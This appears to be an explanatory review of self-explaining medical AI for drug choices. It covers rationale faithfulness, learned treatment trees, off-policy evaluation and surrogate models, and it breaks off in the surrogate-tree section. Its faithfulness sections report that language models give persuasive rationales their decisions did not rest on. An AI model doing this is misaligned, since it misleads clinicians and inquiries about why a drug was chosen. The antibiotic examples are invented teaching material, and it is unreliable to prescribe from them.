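# Medical AI that explains its own drug recommendations: methods, faithfulness and the cost in accuracy

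## What it means for a medical AI to explain a drug choice

A clinical decision support system is software that advises a clinician about a patient. Some of these systems recommend a drug, and some of those also explain the recommendation with a path through a decision tree, a paragraph of prose, a list of guideline passages the system looked up, or a log of the options it scored. The subject has become more pressing as software moves closer to prescribing. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added pilot programs in October 2026 for AI-issued first prescriptions of acne treatments and for refills.

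Anyone who reads a system's reasons for recommending a drug has to find out separately whether the drug is right and whether those reasons produced the recommendation. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

### One patient, two explanations

A 67-year-old woman has a bladder infection and no fever. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is low at 38 ml/minute. Her record also shows that she took the antibiotic trimethoprim two months ago and lists a penicillin allergy. The patient is invented, and the tree below is a teaching example that nobody should prescribe from. The tree's thresholds come from *Urinary tract infection (lower)* (2018), the current guideline from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatment.

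```
Is her eGFR 45 ml/minute or more?
├─ yes → nitrofurantoin
└─ no  → Has she taken trimethoprim in the past 3 months?
         ├─ no  → trimethoprim
         └─ yes → Does her record list a penicillin allergy?
                  ├─ no  → pivmecillinam (a penicillin)
                  └─ yes → fosfomycin, one 3 g dose
```

Her answers are no, yes and yes, so she gets fosfomycin.

The tree is cruder than the guideline. NICE offers nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim as alternative first choices, without ranking them, and judges the risk of resistance from earlier urine cultures, age and local data as well as recent use. It also allows nitrofurantoin, with caution, at an eGFR of 30 to 44 if the bacteria may resist several drugs and the benefit outweighs the risk. More importantly, the tree has no branch for complicated infections. NICE's *UTI (lower)*, a visual summary of the guideline, classes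 an infection as complicated if an underlying disease raises the risk of a serious outcome, and a different guideline then applies. A doctor might well decide that this woman's kidney disease qualifies.

Now suppose that the clinic uses a language model instead, and it returns this (also invented):

> A single 3 g dose of fosfomycin is the best choice. Her kidney function is too low for nitrofurantoin, and her recent course of trimethoprim makes resistance more likely. Pivmecillinam is a penicillin, so her allergy excludes it.

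The drug and the three facts are the same, but the reasons relate to the choice differently. Researchers have terms for this difference.

### The basic terms

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no conditions that branch until they reach a recommendation. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a project that turns guidelines into code for training a medical language model, defines this formally. A guideline recommendation is a function Y = f(X), where X = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the clinical variables and Y is the action the guideline prescribes. In the tree that represents f, each internal node holds one condition on X, such as eGFR ≥ 45, and each leaf holds one action. The decision path is the sequence of conditions checked for a given patient from the top of the tree to a leaf. This woman's path has three steps, while a woman with an eGFR of 60 would have a one-step path that doesn't include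 her allergies.

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every patient state. The tree is a policy that puts all the probability on one drug in each patient state. A guideline can also become a policy once someone settles its ambiguities. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) had to adopt a "conservative interpretation" of an American guideline for bladder infections to write it as explicit rules, so that it could be evaluated on patient records from two academic medical centers.

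The policy covers every patient, while a rationale consists of the reasons a system gives, in any form, for a single recommendation about one patient. The woman's decision path and the language model's paragraph are both rationales.

Chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came earlier. In the paragraph above, the drug comes before the three reasons, so the written reasons cannot have produced the choice, although the same considerations may have influenced it inside the model or in hidden text that the model wrote beforehand. If the reasons had come first, they could have influenced the choice, but the order alone would not prove that they did.

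Both the tree and the language model are self-explaining systems, since each outputs its own reasons without a separate explainer. Suppose instead that the clinic uses a neural network that outputs only "fosfomycin", and a second program probes the network and reports that eGFR weighed most heavily. That report is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a method or model that did not make the decision produced it afterwards. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual distinction between models simple enough for a person to follow directly and models that need such secondary methods. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods can show which inputs influenced a prediction most, but not what association the model had learned between those inputs and the answer.

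### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier work had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A third property, correctness, is whether the recommended drug is the right one. Small changes to the example can show several cases where some of these properties hold and others don't.

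| Recommendation and stated reason | What determined the choice | Faithful? | Plausible? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fosfomycin, because of her kidneys, her recent trimethoprim and her allergy | A line in the notes that this clinic usually gives fosfomycin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fosfomycin, because her record number is close to those of past fosfomycin patients | Exactly that | Yes | No | Yes |
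| Pivmecillinam, because her eGFR is below 45 and she took trimethoprim recently | Exactly that, in a tree built without the allergy question | Yes | Yes, to a hurried reader | No |
| Pivmecillinam, because it is unrelated to penicillin and so safe for her | A line in the notes that this clinic usually gives pivmecillinam | No | Yes, to a reader who does not know the drug | No |
| Pivmecillinam, because she has no allergies | A blank field that the software read in place of her allergy list | Yes | No, to anyone who knows her | No |

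In the top row, the woman gets the right drug, but the model that copied the clinic's habit could harm the next patient. If her eGFR were 60 instead of 38 and nothing else changed (a counterfactual edit), the tree would switch to nitrofurantoin, while that model would still recommend fosfomycin. In the bottom row, the system is wrong, but readers can spot the mistake because the stated reason is the one it used.

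Three of the plausibility entries depend on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the same point about diagnosis in *From Plausible to Actionable*: a layperson may find technical language convincing where a doctor sees flawed reasoning.

According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), language models give plausible explanations of their own answers by default because training on huge amounts of human text rewards human-like answers. Plausible reasons can accompany a wrong treatment. In a cancer case from *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of language models on guideline-based treatment decisions, a model chose the wrong option and defended it with a reasonable-sounding rationale that overlooked the patient's complete response in the lungs. When the prompt included the guideline's decision tree, the model chose correctly and its explanation followed the tree. Experiments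 are needed to determine whether either rationale was faithful, and Afolabi and colleagues, among others, have found stated reasons that did not drive the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a panel of doctors could not tell from reading a rationale whether it is faithful to how the model chose a drug, because people who do not already know how the model works can only judge how convincing the rationale sounds. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves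 something out.

They are also suspicious of models that people call inherently interpretable, because that claim needs checking like any other. It is easy to check for the antibiotic tree, where the path is the computation as long as the software issuing the recommendation really runs the tree. But a faithful path explains the result only in terms of the tree. It doesn't explain why the cut-off is 45, and other authorities set it elsewhere. *Uncomplicated UTI in nonpregnant females*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), rules out nitrofurantoin only below an eGFR of 30. A tree built on that threshold would stop at its first question and recommend nitrofurantoin for this woman. A local hospital guideline, *Urinary Tract Infections*, ranks cefalexin ahead of fosfomycin for an eGFR between 30 and 45. Each tree's path would be faithful, but what counted as the correct drug would depend on the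 guideline behind the tree.

A recommendation can also be right while its stated reasons are medically wrong. If the model had recommended fosfomycin because the woman was allergic to trimethoprim, the drug would match the tree but the path to it would not. Shen and colleagues measured this gap on 300 decisions drawn from guidelines that their model had not seen in training. The model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, but the figure fell to about 59% or 60%, depending on which of two language models did the grading, when the stated conditions also had to support that action. In roughly one case in eleven, then, the action was right but the stated conditions did not support it. This test measures only whether the reasons are correct, so a model could pass it with reasons it never used.

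### Four ways to score a drug decision

Researchers judge whether a system picks the right drug in four main ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the verdict.

The easiest way to score a system's recommendations is to compare them with what clinicians prescribed, which requires only old records. This method counts clinicians' mistakes as correct, so a system that matched every prescription, including needless antibiotics, would score 100%.

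Guideline adherence is the share of recommendations that agree with a published guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of adherence with 3,200 written scenarios based on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Of these, 800 concern treatment, and the rest concern diagnosis, investigations and complications. A language model grades each answer on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counts as adherent. Adherence doesn't account for cases where departing from the guideline is good medicine, perhaps because the patient has several diseases at once.

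Exam accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that a system answers correctly. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that leading models now score around 90% or higher on medical licensing questions, which makes them hard to distinguish by score. These exams also don't test whether a system can come up with the options itself, because each question lists them.

Estimated patient outcome comes closest to what the patient cares about, which is whether she would have recovered. If no clinic has yet followed a policy, researchers have to estimate this from records of patients treated in other ways, a technique called off-policy evaluation. The estimate misses anything the records leave out, such as how a patient looked when a doctor chose a stronger drug because of it. Bladder infections are an unusually favorable case. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed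 Outcomes* (2020) describes how a laboratory can grow the bacteria and test each antibiotic against them, which shows after several days whether the drugs the patient did not get would also have worked on the bacteria.

In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, structured summaries of 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital and compared its antibiotics with those the doctors had started in the first 24 hours. The two regimens were identical in only 11.6% of admissions and had no drug in common in 70.0%, so the model did badly when judged by agreement with the doctors. It did better than the doctors on two other measures. It broke the team's rules against unjustified use of three broad-spectrum groups of antibiotics in 4.9% of admissions, against 17.0% for the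 doctors. In the 158 admissions where laboratory results allowed a check, the model's regimen was active against the bacteria in 110 and the doctors' in 97. The results on the rules deserve some caution because the rules penalize only excess, and the model could not break them in the five admissions where it recommended no antibiotic.

Treatment plans that experts rate highly do not guarantee better health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model. The odds that expert reviewers rated a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the group with the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of that group's patients and 2.0% of the other group's, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

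Guidelines can also give equal rank to drugs that differ in effectiveness. ContagionLive's *Nitrofurantoin Superior to Fosfomycin for Uncomplicated UTI* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which 74% of women recovered within a week on a five-day course of nitrofurantoin, compared with 59% on a single dose of fosfomycin. Most guidelines treat both as first-line drugs, though NICE advises only three days of nitrofurantoin. A system that always chose fosfomycin could score well on adherence to such a guideline while leaving more women with symptoms.

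### What the reasons are for

The most immediate use of an explanation is catching errors. A prescriber who reads "she has no allergies" about a woman with a penicillin allergy can stop the prescription, and a developer can look for a blank allergy field. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat a language model's rationale as an argument to weigh, without assuming that it describes how the model decided. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are consistent only where the reader can check each claim independently, as with an allergy list. A rationale with no false statements is weak evidence that the system made no mistake.

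Patients want reasons too. This woman may ask why she cannot have the tablets that worked last time. The medical answer, that recent use makes resistance more likely, is useful to her even if the model chose fosfomycin for a different reason. Faithfulness matters more if she wants to contest the decision.

It matters most for assigning responsibility. NICE states that its guideline does not override the professional's responsibility to decide what suits the individual patient, so the prescriber cannot simply blame the tree. If the woman has an allergic reaction to pivmecillinam, an inquiry will need to establish whether the fault lay in her record, the software or the prescriber's reading of either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists both assigning blame and persuading people as uses of explanation, and an explanation built to persuade could lead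 the inquiry to the wrong conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning.

Regulators also ask for explanations, a demand that Atakishiyev and colleagues connect to the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law. Their needs differ from a prescriber's, since someone auditing thousands of prescriptions may learn more from the whole treatment policy, if it is simple enough to read, than from individual rationales.

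## Decision trees that choose the treatment

The antibiotic tree for the woman with a bladder infection came from a guideline, so people chose its questions and cut-offs. A learning algorithm can also build a tree from the records of past patients. The learned tree's decision path is just as faithful, whereas a surrogate tree's path may not be, because a surrogate only imitates another model. But the learned tree's questions come from what past doctors did or how past patients fared, which changes what a prescriber can learn from the path.

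### How a tree learns from records

Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, describes the standard method for building these trees. The algorithm starts with all the patients in one group. It considers every way to split the group in two using a threshold on one variable, and keeps the split that leaves the treatments least mixed within the new groups. It then repeats this in each new group.

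A common measure of mixing is the Gini index, Q = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the group that got drug k. Q is 0 if everyone got the same drug, and with two drugs it is at most 0.5. The algorithm picks the split with the lowest G = n₁Q₁ + n₂Q₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two new groups and Q₁ and Q₂ are their Gini indices.

Take invented records of 100 women with bladder infections, of whom 60 got nitrofurantoin and 40 got fosfomycin. Before any split, Q = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the total is 48. Here are two candidate splits:

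| Split | One group | Other group | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR 45 or more, or below 45 | 54 nitrofurantoin, 6 fosfomycin | 6 nitrofurantoin, 34 fosfomycin | 10.8 + 10.2 = 21.0 |
| Age under 65, or 65 and over | 35 nitrofurantoin, 15 fosfomycin | 25 nitrofurantoin, 25 fosfomycin | 21.0 + 25.0 = 46.0 |

The algorithm splits on eGFR. It has no knowledge of kidneys, and the split wins only because the doctors' choices followed eGFR closely.

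Without a limit, the splitting could continue until the tree had memorized individual patients. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, tried maximum depths of two to nine questions and minimum leaf sizes of 1% to 5% of the training records. Pruning instead grows a large tree and then collapses the leaves that add little accuracy. Both methods produce a smaller tree, which is easier to read but may fit the data less well.

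The Gini objective depends only on what doctors prescribed, so a tree grown this way models current practice. Researchers call that practice the behavior policy, and they call building a model of it behavior cloning. The alternative is to choose treatments for their results, by looking for the policy π with the best expected outcome. This expected outcome is the policy value, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], where X describes the patient, π(X) is the treatment the policy gives her, and Y(a) is the outcome she would have on treatment a.

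The two goals can conflict within a single leaf. Suppose that among the 40 women with a low eGFR, 24 of the 34 on fosfomycin recovered within a week (71%), as did 5 of the 6 on nitrofurantoin (83%). A tree that imitates doctors recommends fosfomycin because most of the women received it, while a tree that maximizes the observed recovery rate recommends nitrofurantoin, based on six women whom doctors had selected for it. Imitation preserves doctors' bad habits along with their good ones. Maximizing the observed recovery rate can correct the bad habits, but it can also attribute to the drug a difference in recovery that came from how doctors chose the patients.

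### POETREE and the growing record

An ordinary decision tree needs a fixed list of variables, but a patient's record grows with every visit. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) introduces a tree that imitates clinicians' decisions and carries a memory from one visit to the next.

The tree's questions are soft, meaning that each answer is a probability. At each node, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is σ(w·x + b), where x holds the patient's measurements, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching each leaf, and the tree returns the treatment probabilities stored in the most likely leaf. Soft questions let the algorithm improve all the weights together in small steps. The algorithm starts with a single question, then splits leaves one at a time,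 keeping a split if it improves predictions on patients held out from training. At the end, it prunes branches that few patients reach.

Each leaf also outputs a short list of numbers that summarizes the patient's history, which the tree uses along with her new measurements at the next visit. The leaf predicts those measurements too, to help show what the doctor expected the action to achieve.

Pace and colleagues make the tree readable by keeping only the largest weight at each node, which turns the soft question into a threshold on one variable. The history numbers can shift that threshold, so a patient may face a different one at her second visit. The printed path shows the new threshold, but the shift comes from numbers that have no clinical names. If a clinic ran the full weighted tree but showed doctors the simplified one, the displayed path would only approximate how the recommendation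 was computed.

Pace and colleagues tested how well POETREE predicted doctors' actions using the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case in which the doctor acted above one in which the doctor did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For antibiotic prescribing in 4,222 intensive-care patients, POETREE scored 0.68, a neural network with memory 0.67 and a plain tree without history 0.50. POETREE's score means that it missed much of what drove these decisions. For ordering brain scans in 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's disease study, the scores, in the same order, were 0.62, 0.59 and 0.53. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions and gave POETREE 8.3 out of 10, the plain tree 9.3 and the neural network 0.3.

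Matsson later found that plain trees given a few hand-made summaries did better than recurrent trees of the POETREE type on all four tasks. The summaries were the latest measurements, the last treatment and running totals of earlier events. The plain trees scored 0.965 against the recurrent trees' 0.900 for choosing rheumatoid arthritis drugs, 0.923 against 0.770 for treating sepsis, 0.967 against 0.819 for flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and 0.650 against 0.628 for ordering brain scans.

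### Hyperboxes: rules joined by OR

POETREE only describes what doctors do. *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) instead chooses treatments to improve outcomes, and it replaces the tree with a short list of rules. Each rule is a hyperbox, a set of ranges that a patient's measurements must all fall inside. In one illustration, patients get a drug if they are at most 60 years old, weigh at most 80 kg and have mild symptoms, or if they are at most 40, weigh at most 80 kg and have severe symptoms. Patients outside every box get the other treatment.

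Finding the boxes is difficult because any subset of the n patients in the records spans one, which gives up to about 2ⁿ candidates. The algorithm starts with a few boxes, solves for the best combination, and then searches for another box that would improve the result. It adds that box and solves again, repeating until no candidate helps. The final policy may use at most M boxes, and doctors can set M according to how many rules they are willing to read.

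The score that guides this search combines a model of patients' outcomes with a model of how doctors assigned the treatments. It is "doubly robust", meaning that it gives a consistent estimate if either model is right. Tschernutter and colleagues also proved that the rules can approximate practically any policy with enough boxes and enough patients, but the proof doesn't cover rules with only the five or so boxes that a doctor would want to read.

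In the main simulation, the treatment helped only patients with an odd number of negative values among four variables. Hyperboxes had lower regret (the gap between a policy's average outcome and the best achievable one) than decision trees and lists of if-then rules, and with more boxes they matched a neural network. The trees barely beat a simple linear score, probably because no single variable in this simulation helps predict who benefits, so an algorithm that picks one split at a time has no basis for choosing. The test was easier than real use because every method received the true outcome and treatment-assignment functions, which nobody has for real patients.

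Tschernutter and colleagues then learned a policy from 1,056 patients in an HIV trial that randomly assigned zidovudine alone or with zalcitabine. Nine of ten practitioners rated the resulting policies as interpretable, and nine of ten would consider using them. Those ratings concern readability, and the policy's true effect on patients is unknown.

The form of the rules also makes the rationales uneven. A patient inside one box gets a positive reason for her treatment. A patient inside two boxes has two reasons, and Tschernutter and colleagues suggest showing either both boxes or only the larger one. A patient outside all the boxes learns only that no rule applied to her.

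### Scoring a policy on other doctors' patients

Off-policy evaluation scores an untried policy by giving more weight to past patients who happened to get the treatments that the new policy favors.

Write sₜ for a patient's state at step t, aₜ for her treatment and rₜ for the reward, a number that scores the result. Let μ be the behavior policy and π the new policy. The probability of her entire record is the probability that the policy chose those treatments, multiplied by the probability that her body responded as it did. Her body responds to the drug regardless of who chose it, so the response terms are the same under μ and π. They cancel in the ratio, which leaves a weight:

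w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

The weight w is how many times likelier a patient's record would be under the new policy π than under the old one. The estimated value of π is the average of w × (r₁ + … + r_T) over past patients. Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which adds a small bias but makes the estimate steadier.

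The method assumes that doctors sometimes gave each treatment the new policy would give, a condition called overlap. It also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers have to estimate μ because doctors don't record their own probabilities. One way is to use a tree that imitates the doctors.

A small example shows how the estimate fails. Suppose 1,000 patients each made three visits, and at every visit doctors gave drug A with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.1. A policy of always giving A matches the full record of about 729 patients (0.9³ = 0.729), each with a weight of 1.37. A policy of always giving B matches about one patient (0.1³ = 0.001), with a weight of 1,000, so the estimated recovery rate under that policy is 100% if that patient recovered and zero otherwise.

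The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how many patients an estimate really depends on.

| New policy | Patients with any weight | Largest share held by one patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 729 | 0.1% | 729 |
| A or B by coin toss at each visit | 1,000 | 12.5% | 47 |
| Always B | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Even the coin toss, which uses every patient's record, has an effective sample size of 47 patients. The ratios multiply at every visit, so the problem gets worse as treatment gets longer.

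### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. As Matsson describes the method, the team sorted patients' conditions into clusters and counted how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each treatment. The team used those counts to work out which doses should lead to the most survivors. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments.

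This was reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. It was "offline" because the algorithm learned from fixed records and never treated anyone. A doctor could find out which cluster a patient belonged to, but the clusters were not defined by a list of conditions that she could check.

Matsson summarizes a later analysis that compared the AI Clinician with doctors on ten typical patient states. In one of the two states that best described patients at the start of treatment, the AI Clinician used vasopressors more aggressively than doctors, possibly beyond the range where overlap holds. The estimated value for that state was also less certain. When Matsson applied a similar clustering method to rheumatoid arthritis, the evaluation used 779 patient histories on average, but the effective sample size was 3. Giving every treatment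 at least a 1% chance raised the effective sample size only to 5.

### Nineteen decisions about low blood pressure

Policies learned this way are safer to evaluate if they depart from practice only where doctors already disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) based their method on this idea in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure and reduced treatment to four options: none, fluids, vasopressors or both.

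The researchers first learned a measure of similarity between patients, using the variables that best predicted doctors' choices and others that clinicians thought important. Then they looked for moments when very similar patients had received different treatments, counting a treatment only if at least 20 close neighbors had received it. Clustering those moments reduced 102,844 time points to 19 decision regions. The method makes recommendations only in those regions and follows usual practice everywhere else. A doctor can read the whole result in one figure, although it isn't a tree.

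Zhang and colleagues learned three versions of the policy, each with a different definition of success: higher blood pressure, a lower estimated risk of death, or survival to 30 days. Their estimated values ranged from −0.48 to −0.30, against −0.67 for current practice (less negative is better). The effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, against 1,000 for current practice, so these estimates are based on far more patients than the AI Clinician's method could use in rheumatoid arthritis.

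Reading the policy revealed problems that were not visible in the scores. In one region, patients had already received a lot of fluid and needed high levels of oxygen. Doctors may withhold fluid from such patients to keep it out of their lungs, but the policy recommended fluids and vasopressors together. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm therefore estimated little benefit from treating them. A hospital that adopted this policy because of its score could withhold treatment from its sickest patients.

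### Keeping what most doctors do

Matsson and colleagues took the idea of staying close to practice much further in 2025. Their method fits a tree to doctors' choices, then keeps only the k most common treatments in each leaf and scales up their probabilities to add to 1. With k = 1, every patient in a leaf gets the leaf's most common treatment.

In the low-eGFR leaf of the invented example, 85% of the women got fosfomycin, so the policy with k = 1 gives fosfomycin to everyone in that leaf. Each woman who got it has a weight of only 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18. If k is larger, the policy stays closer to practice and the doctor chooses among the k options. A second version picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in that leaf.

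In long-term illness, most patients stay on the same drug from visit to visit, so an ordinary tree splits on the previous drug early and then repeats the same splits under each drug. Matsson and colleagues therefore used one tree to predict whether the patient switches drugs and another to predict which drug she switches to. The first tree gives the probability of switching, p, so the probability of staying is 1 − p, and the second tree divides p among the other drugs. A third tree predicts the first prescription. This combination predicted doctors' choices better than a neural network with memory for rheumatoid arthritis (an AUROC of 0.949 against 0.918), but slightly worse for sepsis (0.868 against 0.881).

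The team tested the policies on two sets of records. The first covered 1,565 American patients with rheumatoid arthritis who were starting a biologic or similar targeted drug. The policies chose among eight options, mostly drug classes, and the reward was 10 minus the patient's next score on a disease activity index, where 10 separates low from moderate activity. The second covered the first 24 hours of treatment for 11,482 patients with sepsis, and the options were the same 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors as in the AI Clinician. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The team repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of each dataset and compared the results with four kinds of offline reinforcement learning, two of which were designed to stay near current practice.

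| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
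| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The last row shows most clearly why the sample sizes should be read before the values. Choosing sepsis doses at random has an estimated value of 97.9, which, with rewards of +100 and −100, corresponds to 99% survival, compared with 86% under current practice. That estimate is based on the equivalent of one or two patients, who evidently survived. Three of the four reinforcement-learning policies also look far better than current practice in sepsis, but their estimates are based on almost as little data.

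The evidence for the tree policies is stronger. In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment lowered disease activity by an estimated 1.8 points per visit compared with current practice, and the middle half of the 50 estimates (0.4 to 0.8) was well above the range for current practice (−1.2 to −1.0). In sepsis, the estimate for the most common treatment had an effective sample size of only 64, and its range overlapped with that of current practice. Keeping the three most common treatments gave a firmer result, with a range of 73.7 to 76.6 against 70.7 to 72.2 for current practice, which corresponds to nearly two more survivors per 100 patients. These ranges come from repeatedly dividing up the same patients, so they don't show how the policies would perform in another hospital.

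The arthritis result also shows less than it seems to. In the switching tree that Matsson presents, switching is more likely than not in only one leaf, which holds about 1% of the visits. After the first prescription, a policy of always choosing the most common option would therefore keep almost every patient on their current drug. Patients who stay on a drug are often those for whom it works, and the weights correct for this only as far as the recorded variables capture it. When Matsson and colleagues raised the probability of switching instead, estimated disease activity also mostly fell, although the estimates became much less certain. If both less and more switching seem to beat current practice, neither estimate is a good reason to change treatment yet.

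A path through such a tree shows which group a patient belongs to and what most doctors gave that group. This rationale is faithful and helps a doctor check whether a prescription is unusual, but it contains no medical reason for the drug.

### Where learned trees go wrong

All patients in a leaf get the same recommendation, however much they differ in ways the tree never checked. A minimum leaf size makes this worse for rare conditions. If each leaf must hold at least 1% of the records, an allergy that affects one patient in 500 can never have its own leaf, even if ignoring it would be fatal. The treatments are also coarse, since the arthritis policy chooses mostly among drug classes and the blood-pressure policy doesn't specify doses.

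A small change in the data can also change the questions in a decision tree. Suppose the 100 women could also be split on creatinine, the blood measurement from which laboratories calculate eGFR. The two splits sort 99 of the women identically and disagree about one, who has a low eGFR, a creatinine level below the cut-off and a prescription for fosfomycin. The eGFR split is chosen because its total is lower, at 21.0 against 22.5. If her doctor had prescribed nitrofurantoin instead, the creatinine split would have the lower total, at 21.0 against 22.4. One prescription would change the first question in the tree, and possibly everything below it. The path through either tree would be faithful, but a patient whose stated reason changed after a routine update might reasonably question the value of that reason.

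Missing values damage a rationale more directly. In the arthritis records, only 278 of the 1,565 patients had a result for one antibody test at the start of treatment. Matsson and colleagues filled gaps in numerical variables with the average and gaps in categorical variables with the most common value. If a path in the tree used that test, most patients would get a reason based on a filled-in result.

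Matsson describes a way to make trees rely less on missing values, with an example from diagnosis. A standard tree for predicting cognitive impairment began with a brain-scan measurement that 77% of the patients lacked. The alternative method penalizes each candidate split in proportion to how many patients in the group have no value for that variable. The resulting tree started with age, then used a memory test for older patients, and used the scan only for those with low test scores, all of whom had been scanned. The AUROC fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.73, and no prediction depended on a missing value.

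A model can score well on average even when its summary of a patient's history is poor. In Matsson's comparison, a tree given only the previous treatment scored 0.947 for arthritis and 0.906 for sepsis, because doctors usually continue what they started. But in sepsis, models given only the previous treatment did much worse in the first hours of care and for patients whose condition was changing quickly, which is when a doctor has a real decision to make and would most want a reason. A poor summary also distorts off-policy evaluation, because errors in the estimated probabilities multiply across steps, as the weights do.

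The hardest problem is confounding, which occurs when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It could explain the whole difference between the two drugs in the low-eGFR leaf. Suppose 18 of the 40 women were robust and 22 were frail, and doctors could see this but nobody recorded it. The doctors gave nitrofurantoin to six robust women, of whom five recovered. They gave fosfomycin to the other 12 robust women, of whom 10 recovered, and to all 22 frail women, of whom 14 recovered. Robust women did equally well on either drug, at 83%. Fosfomycin looks worse overall, with 24 recoveries out of 34, only because all the frail women got it. How frail women would do on nitrofurantoin is unknown, since none of them got it.

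A tree that maximizes outcomes would switch all 40 women to nitrofurantoin. Off-policy evaluation would also score the switch as an improvement, because it uses the same records, which don't include frailty. More patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and a deeper tree still couldn't split on frailty. Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden factors like this may inflate the estimated value of their outcome-guided policies in particular. Random assignment prevents the problem, which is an advantage of the HIV trial data that Tschernutter and colleagues used.

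Doctors who read a policy may notice that a factor is missing, but the records seldom show what it was. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients from around the times when their doctors had departed from the policy's recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as the patient tolerated it, but no reasons for the specific treatment.

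## Explanations written by a second model

A neural network or a sum of hundreds of small decision trees is a black box, meaning that a person can't follow how it gets from the patient's record to the drug, the way they could with a single tree. Developers often keep such a model because it is accurate and add a second model to explain it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which tests prediction rather than prescribing, the black box had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model trained on the same data. The paper concludes that users can keep that gain while losing little of what the readable model would have shown them.

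The drawback of a post-hoc explanation from a second model is that someone has to check whether it matches the decision. Self-explaining systems are meant to make this check unnecessary.

### Surrogate trees

To build a surrogate tree, developers run the black box on every patient in a set of records, then train a decision tree to predict its outputs rather than what the doctors prescribed. They don't need access to the black box's inner workings.

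Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate g and the black box f give the same output:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

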